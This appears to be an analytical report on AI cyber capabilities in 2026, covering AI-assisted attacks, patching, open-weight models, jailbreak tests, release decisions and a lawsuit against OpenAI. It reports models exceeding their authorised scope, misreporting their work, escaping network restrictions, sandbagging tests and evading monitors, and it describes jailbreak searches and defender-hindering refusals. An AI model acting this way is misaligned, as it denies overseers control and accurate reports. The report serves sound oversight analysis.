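If investigators learned what ARTEX looks like and the share of AI-assisted attacks they recognised rose from 10% to 30%, reports would triple even if the attackers did nothing new. CERT-EU and the FBI both published warnings about ARTEX in November, so some of the apparent increase may reflect better detection. Reports can also understate misuse, because stealthy attacks are the most likely to go unnoticed. A highly capable model used by a patient intelligence service might leave no trace that anyone connects with AI.

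Another possible measure is the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack. In May 2025, NCSC's *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'* said this had already shrunk to days and that AI would almost certainly reduce it further. The best models then had very short horizons on hacking tasks, so AI probably wasn't the main cause of the earlier fall. A later fall would not prove that AI was responsible unless it was clearly faster than the existing trend.

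Even perfect records of attacks wouldn't show what would have happened without the models. GTG-1002 could have attacked some of the same organisations by hand, and a gang that now uses ARTEX may have used other scanners last year. Researchers could better estimate the models' effect by comparing types of attack that AI helps with more and less. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: exploitation of public-facing applications, exploitation of remote services, phishing, or misuse of valid accounts. If automated exploitation is making a large difference, the first two should grow faster than misuse of valid accounts, after allowing for existing trends in each.

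The release dates of open-weight models can also be compared with the dates of attacks, though this is weak evidence. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, planned to publish the parameters of its Kimi K3 model by 27 July, and the FBI dates the ARTEX campaigns from at least August. No public evidence connects the two, and other capable open-weight models were already available. A convincing study would need many releases and a count of attacks that didn't depend on victims guessing which ones used AI.

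### From finding a flaw to installing a fix

A claim that a model "found" a thousand flaws may mean only that it flagged suspicious code in a thousand places. The people who run the software are no safer until someone confirms that the flaws are real, the maintainers release fixes, and those fixes are installed.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 organisations restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, so they could secure important software before similar models became widely available. Mozilla also had early access, and its Firefox 150 release fixed 271 flaws found with the model. OpenAI later used GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox and the Linux kernel.

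| Work | Found | Confirmed | Patched | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on Firefox | 271 | 271 | 271, in Firefox 150 | Depends on users updating |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Firefox | 81 rated high severity | 81, by Mozilla | "Many" | Some fixes, to millions of users |
| GPT-6 Cyber on Linux | 2,308 flagged | 1,724 reproduced | Not in these figures | Not in these figures |

The Firefox results are the stronger evidence of protection. Mozilla, not OpenAI, judged the severity of the 81 flaws. Help Net Security quotes Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead as saying the model "helped us ship fixes to millions of users". Browsers usually update themselves, so most users probably receive a fix soon after its release.

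Grinstead says that GPT-6 Cyber found new high-severity flaws in Firefox even after Mozilla had hardened the browser with several generations of frontier models. This weakens the case for giving defenders a single head start, since they may need one with every new generation. Even so, later attackers can't use the flaws that defenders have already fixed.

The Linux results are stronger evidence about attack than about defence. GPT-6 Cyber's 948 working exploits show that many of the flaws are serious, but not how many have been fixed. Linux runs on servers, phones, routers and industrial equipment, and a fix in the main kernel may take months to reach some of these devices. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) says the company's models had generated patches for critical flaws in browsers, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel by June, but maintainers still have to review and accept generated patches.

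OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) acknowledges that "discovery alone does not protect users" and says many maintainers already receive more reports without having more time to handle them. The programme has security engineers review the findings before they reach a project. OpenAI is describing other people's workload while selling a solution, but a rough calculation supports its description. Spending an hour on each of the 2,308 flaws flagged in Linux would take one person more than a year of full-time work. OpenAI's system couldn't reproduce 584 of them, and maintainers would have had to sort through those too if they had been sent every finding.

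Releasing a fix can also increase the danger for anyone who doesn't install it, because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. If a company installs every fix seven days after release and attackers need five days to develop an exploit, the company is exposed for two days. If a model can develop the exploit in an hour, the company is exposed for almost seven days. ExploitGym measures this kind of exploit development, so it is probably the most relevant benchmark for the attacks seen so far.

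In October, Canada temporarily shut down some government websites to install patches for two PHP flaws, an example of how much work remains after a fix exists. In the UK, the NCSC sent organisations 110,000 notifications and alerts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. That figure doesn't show how many organisations acted on them.

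Industrial systems may be harder to protect. Dragos, which secures industrial equipment, tested OpenAI's models on a mock power plant. Help Net Security quotes Dragos's chief AI officer, Rob T. Lee, as saying a model found two zero-days in software that manages data for protective relays, which cut the power when something goes wrong. The test gave defenders early warning of the flaws. But ITPro notes that older industrial systems can be difficult to patch, so plant operators may have to leave known flaws unpatched for years and rely on isolating the equipment.

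### When safeguards block defenders

The best-known case of safeguards hindering a defender is the July break-in, when commercial models' refusals led Hugging Face to use open-weight models instead. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Hugging Face fended off the attack, though with real effort. The attacking agents ran without OpenAI's production classifiers, so commercial safeguards restricted only the victim in this incident.

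The safeguards may still have been justified, because nobody can count the intruders who gave up that month after being refused. The incident also doesn't show how much the refusals delayed the response, since that would require knowing how long it took and how long it would have taken with a cooperative commercial model of the same ability. The student competition studied by Campbell and colleagues provides broader evidence. Models there refused 12.2% of legitimate requests, but the students could presumably tolerate a delay better than a company under attack.

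In August, OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme with two access tiers for approved defenders. Such schemes help organisations that apply before they need access. A company that has just discovered an intruder may not be able to wait for approval. Developers could reduce this problem by approving likely victims and incident-response firms in advance.

Open-weight models may suit some of this work even when commercial models would not refuse it. An organisation can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send logs containing passwords and customer data to an outside provider. But a defender who switches to a weaker model may miss something that a stronger one would have detected. The gap between the best open-weight models and the best commercial ones limits that loss. It also limits how much capability refusals can deny to an attacker, who can make the same switch.

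### Open-weight models and how long restrictions help

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind frontier closed models, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave open and closed models the same cyber tasks, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results, and compared their release dates. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. The upper end of the range comes from longer simulated attacks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

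By AISI's figure, cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leading model's horizon is about 1.8 times as long as that of a model four months behind, and about 2.8 times as long as that of a model seven months behind. These differences are large for long attacks, but they may hardly matter for the automated exploitation of old flaws that the NCSC has described, because a model well below the frontier can already do it.

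A criminal may care more about price than about having a model that is a few months ahead. AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one Claude run. But extra attempts help only if the model has some chance of success, and DeepSeek did worse on this network than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was already behind the frontier at its release.

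Safeguards made little difference in these tests. AISI could get past DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again. AISI's estimate may slightly understate what the open-weight models can do, since it didn't tune its set-up to maximise their performance.

In June, Uren's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (2026) argued that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos Preview irrelevant. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 the following month. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported mixed results.

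| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, flaws turned into full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| The Last Ones, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

The exploit results count strongly against Uren's conclusion. The leading closed models could turn about half of the flaws into full control of the program, while Kimi K3 could do this with none. Because the test covered only 41 flaws, Kimi K3's true success rate could be as high as about 7%, still far below half. At least for this skill, restricting the best models in July withheld a capability that attackers couldn't download.

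Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts. The first closed model to complete it had done so only about three months earlier, in three of ten attempts, and the samples are too small to distinguish the two results statistically. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gives it access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. Moonshot later published the model's parameters, as TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms.

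How much time a restriction gains therefore depends on the skill. Three months wasn't enough for an open-weight model to catch up at writing exploits against a modern browser engine, but it was enough for one to succeed occasionally at an attack along a planted route through a weak network. An average lag hides this difference, and many real organisations look more like the weak network than the browser engine.

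The NCSC expects open models to match Astra's cyber capability during 2027, based on a lag that Peter Haigh put at four to six months. AISI's slightly wider range would put the match between January and April 2027, counting from Astra's release in September 2026. This projection is rough because AISI made its estimate before any open-weight model had matched the unusually large jumps of April 2026. AISI says the earlier lag doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat those jumps.

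The value of a few months' delay depends on how defenders use it. Suppose defenders find a flaw with a restricted model and release a fix immediately, and half of the remaining vulnerable systems install it every two months. A quarter of the systems would still be vulnerable after four months, and about 9% after seven. The extra three months would therefore protect nearly two thirds of the systems still vulnerable at four months. If nobody installs the fix, the delay achieves nothing for that flaw.

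Haigh advises organisations to install fixes within hours instead of days. He also wants them to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they can't patch, scan or monitor. Until they do, he advises them to assume that attackers may already be inside, Help Net Security reports.

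## What assessments changed in release decisions

Developers partly determine how much time defenders have to install fixes when they choose which models to release and to whom. OpenAI and Anthropic made eight notable release decisions between February and November 2026.

| Model | Cyber capability | Other evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February | Treated as High, as a precaution | OpenAI's earliest safeguards for a High model | Released |
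| Claude Mythos Preview, April | First to complete The Last Ones | Early use by defenders, including Mozilla | Limited to selected organisations |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | One model, so one level of ability | Stronger safeguards on Fable 5 | Released in two versions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, by July | High | Request from the US government | Limited preview, then wider release |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | Critical | More refusals, no honeypot attempts | Released, with advanced cyber work restricted |
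| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Better at complex tasks in general | Exceeded its scope and misreported its work | Shelved |
| GPT-6 Cyber, November | Critical | Few honeypot failures | Vetted customers only |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November | Critical | Weaker resistance to jailbreaks | Released after OpenAI adjusted refusals |

To judge these release decisions, it helps to ask whether the capability score alone would have led to the same decision, whether the decision reduced harm or only delayed access, and whether a rival's release cancelled the effect. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 under different decisions, so the answers come from comparing cases, and some are little better than educated guesses.

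### Astra from pause to release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. OpenAI paused any internal Astra work that didn't meet its new security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and monitors that read the model's written reasoning whenever it worked as an agent.

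OpenAI had already paused certain frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. It held back larger runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for longer. It restarted the main run on 28 August but was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September, the day it rated Astra Critical.

The strongest evidence for that rating came from Astra's attacks on a real browser and a real operating system. The experts who supervised them could step in for safety but weren't allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research, according to Astra's system card. This removes most of the doubt about how much human help Astra had. Astra took 29 hours to break the browser, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the public version's protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another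 12 hours. Astra gained full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

A Critical rating requires success against many hardened systems, and two targets are too few to show that. OpenAI also tested Astra on 22 challenges based on software similar to what it uses internally to run code, read files and filter network traffic. All but one of the flaws were zero-days. Astra solved ten of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. This result makes Astra's capability look broader. However, OpenAI surrounds such software with further layers of protection, so breaking one component is much easier than breaking a whole hardened system.

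The evidence on safeguards had also changed. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, the share of requests refused rose from 59% for Sol to 91.5% for Astra, so the share of successful jailbreaks fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%.

Astra's improvement over Sol is probably real, but smaller than the gap between the two headline figures. OpenAI had other models write the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, so Sol was likely to do badly. It also used some of these attacking models to generate Astra's training data. To check whether Astra had only learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacker not used in training. Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts overall, so even if it refused every familiar one, it must have refused about 83% of the unfamiliar ones.

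Astra's 8.5% failure rate is still high if an attacker can keep trying. With ten independent prompts, at least one would get past Astra 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10), compared with more than 99% for Sol. But this test covers only the model's own refusals. The released product also has classifiers that screen requests and answers, so its failure rate should be much lower.

OpenAI tested the whole product as well. Known cyber jailbreaks didn't produce successful exploits on ExploitBench, and four outside organisations found no jailbreak that unlocked forbidden work while leaving the model able to do it well. But OpenAI's own automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write exploits. One part of that search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a high-end chip. OpenAI added protections against the jailbreaks it found, but the search was still finding new ones,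 so there is little reason to think it had found them all. The company expects some broadly reusable jailbreaks to exist for any model of this kind.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Vetted organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders, got access first, while ordinary subscribers had to wait. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that chief executive Sam Altman apologised within hours for a "messy rollout". OpenAI also began monitoring customers' agents for unauthorised actions. The monitor can pause or end a task, but it runs alongside the agent, so some harm may happen before it reacts.

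The controls OpenAI had built over the summer didn't prevent another escape later in September, when an agent got through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped the affected training run and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable systems, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

### Whether the capability score would have been enough

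Between 7 August and 3 September, the finding about Astra's capability became more serious, yet OpenAI went from pausing work on the model to releasing it. A rule based on capability alone would have supported continuing the pause. The evidence on safeguards is the obvious explanation, and commercial pressure is another possible one. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributed because OpenAI made the judgement itself.

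Anthropic's release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a decision that a capability score can't explain. They are the same model, so they have the same underlying ability, but their safeguards differ because Anthropic was willing to let each group of users do different things with it.

GPT-5.6 is almost another such case. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave the model to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. When OpenAI later released it more widely, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave the same High rating. But OpenAI's own assessment apparently didn't cause the initial limit, so this is weak evidence that joint assessment changes outcomes.

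Capability explains more of the two earliest decisions. OpenAI had announced its plans for High-rated models in December 2025, so when it applied the rating to GPT-5.3-Codex two months later, stronger safeguards followed more or less automatically. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public also fits a simple capability rule, since no other model had then completed AISI's simulated company attack. But such a rule doesn't explain why Anthropic gave the model to more than 40 organisations, which required a judgement about who would use it and what they would do.

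OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to refuse less than Astra, even though it is better at most security work. A rule based on capability would have made it refuse more. To compensate, OpenAI limited the model to Daybreak Red, the programme's most permissive tier, and added identity checks, account security requirements and monitoring.

In August, OpenAI stopped internal work on the suspicion of Critical capability alone, because it didn't yet have the safeguards it wanted. The Sol model it released in September was rated only High. By November, OpenAI believed it had the safeguards, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol after rating both Critical.

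### GPT-6.1 Astra, stopped over its behaviour

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it on 28 September. Digital Trends reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, adds that the model sometimes went beyond its task without checking back for instructions.

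OpenAI would probably have released GPT-6.1 Astra if it had considered only a capability score. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, which had a Critical rating, and it had safeguards for models at that level. Nothing in the public explanation suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra had become too good at hacking.

Jain described a trade-off in OpenAI's effort to reduce what it calls model laziness, where a model stops before finishing a task. GPT-6.1 Astra stopped early less often but was more likely to continue without permission, sometimes using unsafe outside tools. This makes it harder to assess capability and behaviour separately, because the persistence that helps a model develop exploits may also lead it to treat a missing permission as an obstacle to get around. If so, developers need to retest behaviour whenever they train for persistence, even if the model's cyber scores barely change.

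A rival's release is also less likely to cancel the benefit of withholding a model when the problem is bad behavior rather than a dangerous capability. An attacker who can't get one hacking model will look for another. Nobody goes looking for an agent that exceeds its instructions, though customers may still end up with one from a rival by accident.

Vetting customers reduces deliberate misuse, but it doesn't solve this problem either, because a model can overstep even when working for a trustworthy customer.

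It is unclear how much harm OpenAI avoided by shelving the model, because the delay may have been short. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, find out what had gone wrong, and train with rewards for the right behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later.

The GPT-6.2 release makes it hard to tell what standard OpenAI applies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's finding that both GPT-6.2 models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons Jain gave for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra. The fault may well be much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI's framework contains no numerical limit, so an outsider can't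 check whether the new model met the same standard or OpenAI changed it.

### Whether restrictions reduced harm

Daybreak is OpenAI's main way of giving defenders more access than the public gets. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders less restricted access to general models, and Daybreak Red adds models trained for security work, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*. Both tiers require identity checks and legal undertakings. OpenAI's own tests show how much the Blue tier changes what a user can do.

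| Requests completed | Sol, standard access | Sol, Blue | Astra, standard access | Astra, Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a proof of concept | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Testing a system by attacking it | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |
| Advanced attack work | 1.5% | 2% | n/a | 3.5% |

Astra completes 2.4% of proofs of concept under standard access and 92% under Blue, although the model's ability is the same. Access rules therefore strongly affect what an honest user can do. They probably matter less for a determined attacker, since these tests include no one trying to get around the restrictions.

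The rules also depend on who passes the vetting. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. If there were 5,000 participants and criminals took over one account in a thousand each year, attackers would gain defenders' access through five accounts a year. OpenAI lists stolen accounts and work outside the approved purpose among its risks, and it gives individual members only standard access until they turn on stronger account security.

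The best evidence of benefit comes from fixes to software. Mythos Preview helped Mozilla repair hundreds of flaws before attackers could obtain a similar model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a CyberScoop report that the affected software's owners had patched everything GPT-6 Cyber found in the preview, including the 948 Linux flaws for which it wrote exploits. The article also cites TechCrunch, which reported only that OpenAI had prepared patches for 948 potential issues.

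TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux work at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. That is cheap for a large company or a government, but a well-funded attacker could afford it too, so restricting access to the model matters more than one might assume from the cost of running it.

The evidence that restrictions prevented attacks is much weaker. The attacks the NCSC has described since September exploit familiar weaknesses, so withholding Astra's ability to find zero-days couldn't have stopped them. It may have prevented other, worse attacks, but there would be no record of them.

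Restrictions also hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were encountering high refusal rates across frontier models. Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Their complaint is most persuasive for advanced attack work, where Blue barely helps, and less so for everyday defence, because Blue raises the completion rate for finding, analysing and patching flaws to 100% in OpenAI's tests.

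The August pause on Astra mostly delayed access for attackers and defenders alike, so by itself it gave defenders no head start. OpenAI partly made up for this by offering vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, three days after its warning. That model completed 95% of requests for advanced attack work, up from 57.3% for the previous cyber version. The pause did more to protect outsiders from OpenAI's own agents, because it stopped inadequately contained work with a model that might have been able to break out.

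### Whether rivals cancelled the effect

GPT-5.5 came out soon after Mythos Preview and performed as well on The Last Ones as the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic could therefore no longer limit that level of ability to itself and its chosen partners by restricting access to its own model.

Whether this cancelled the effect depends on OpenAI's safeguards. Suppose the two models were equally useful to attackers, and every attacker who couldn't get Mythos Preview turned to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's restriction would then keep its value in proportion to the share of them OpenAI's safeguards blocked, so blocking 90% would preserve about 90% of the value. The closest published figure comes from OpenAI's later jailbreak tests, where the GPT-5.5 Thinking model refused 57% of the prompts. That isn't a good estimate of the real block rate, because the prompts were designed to beat models like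 this one and the test left out the classifiers. But it does show that an attacker willing to try several approaches had a reasonable chance of getting past the model's own refusals.

The release of GPT-5.5 would have removed much less of the restriction's value to defenders. A rival's release shortens the time when only defenders have the capability, but it doesn't undo the fixes they have already made.

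Astra had a larger lead, scoring 12 points above its nearest rival on ExploitGym in OpenAI's own comparison at launch. An attacker refused by Astra therefore couldn't get the same skill by switching to another company's model. The comparison used only one benchmark, however, and the NCSC expects open-weight models to close the gap during 2027.

### Companies that grade themselves

Critics object that the developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, decides whether the safeguards are good enough and then earns money from the release. OpenAI's published account of Astra's safeguards summarizes a longer internal report and omits details that could help attackers. Omitting them is reasonable, but it makes OpenAI's decision harder to check.

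OpenAI's answer is to involve outside evaluators. Irregular tested Astra's cyber capability, four organisations attacked its safeguards, and AISI examined how well monitors could follow its reasoning. But AISI had little time and couldn't finish testing whether Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent, which is when monitoring matters most. OpenAI released the model anyway. Outside evaluation is useful, but it is a weak check on the company when the evaluator can't finish its tests or delay the launch.

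A related objection is that a developer can keep adjusting its safeguards until the tests allow a release. GPT-6.2 seems to be an example. OpenAI found that the new models had become easier to jailbreak, adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse, and released them. Mowshowitz credits the company for reporting the problem plainly and describes the problem as partly mitigated.

Developers test models to find weaknesses and fix them. The danger is that a developer fixes only the weaknesses its tests can find. Suppose three serious jailbreaks remain and a search has a 30% chance of finding each one. The search will find nothing 34% of the time (0.7^3), and the product will look safe. Four independent searches would all find nothing only about 1% of the time, so the clean results from four organisations before Astra's launch are fairly good evidence. That evidence is much weaker if all four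 used similar methods, because they would tend to miss the same jailbreaks.

Testing with new attacks after each adjustment is more informative than rerunning the old ones. A developer should also report how many legitimate requests the adjusted model refuses. Otherwise, it can pass almost any jailbreak test by making the model refuse more requests, including legitimate ones from defenders.

Capability tests have a similar weakness, because Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to. This would matter a great deal if a company wanted to rate a later model High rather than Critical because of low scores, though it hardly matters for a model already rated Critical. Mowshowitz argues that tests will become more misleading as models improve, so if alignment scores stay similar between generations, developers are falling behind. That seems plausible given how often these models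 recognise a test, but he infers it from the trend rather than from measurements.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence in the companies' favour. OpenAI gave up a planned launch shortly before its annual developer conference because of its own findings about the model's behaviour. A company that always found a way to approve its models wouldn't have done this. But a critic could answer that OpenAI only needed seven more weeks of adjustment, and the public evidence fits that explanation nearly as well.

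### The California lawsuit

A court may judge part of this process. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. The suit concerns how OpenAI built and tested its models and what it told the public about their safety. It doesn't challenge the High or Critical ratings or the release of any particular model.

That still matters for these assessments, because the ratings depend on tests with some safeguards lowered. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes the state's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment. If a court agreed, a developer could be liable for how it measures a model's capability, even if it never released the model.

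IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports California's claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety, and that its testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the community at large. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta refers to 80 known incidents, but these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks.

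OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This point has some force, since Anthropic and AISI have reported similar failures, but it is a better argument for also suing other developers than for leaving OpenAI alone. Pusateri also said that since July OpenAI has published technical and independent reports and strengthened safeguards, among other steps.

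The penalties could be small. California wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so 80 violations would cost each of the two named OpenAI entities $200,000. A court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. An order on how the company tests would probably have a larger effect. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the state wants a court to ensure that OpenAI develops and tests its models safely. Florida's attorney general has asked a state court for a stricter order, banning the training of new models without independent oversight. Either order would let someone other than the developer say that a test, or the training run before it, should not go ahead. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on California's claims.
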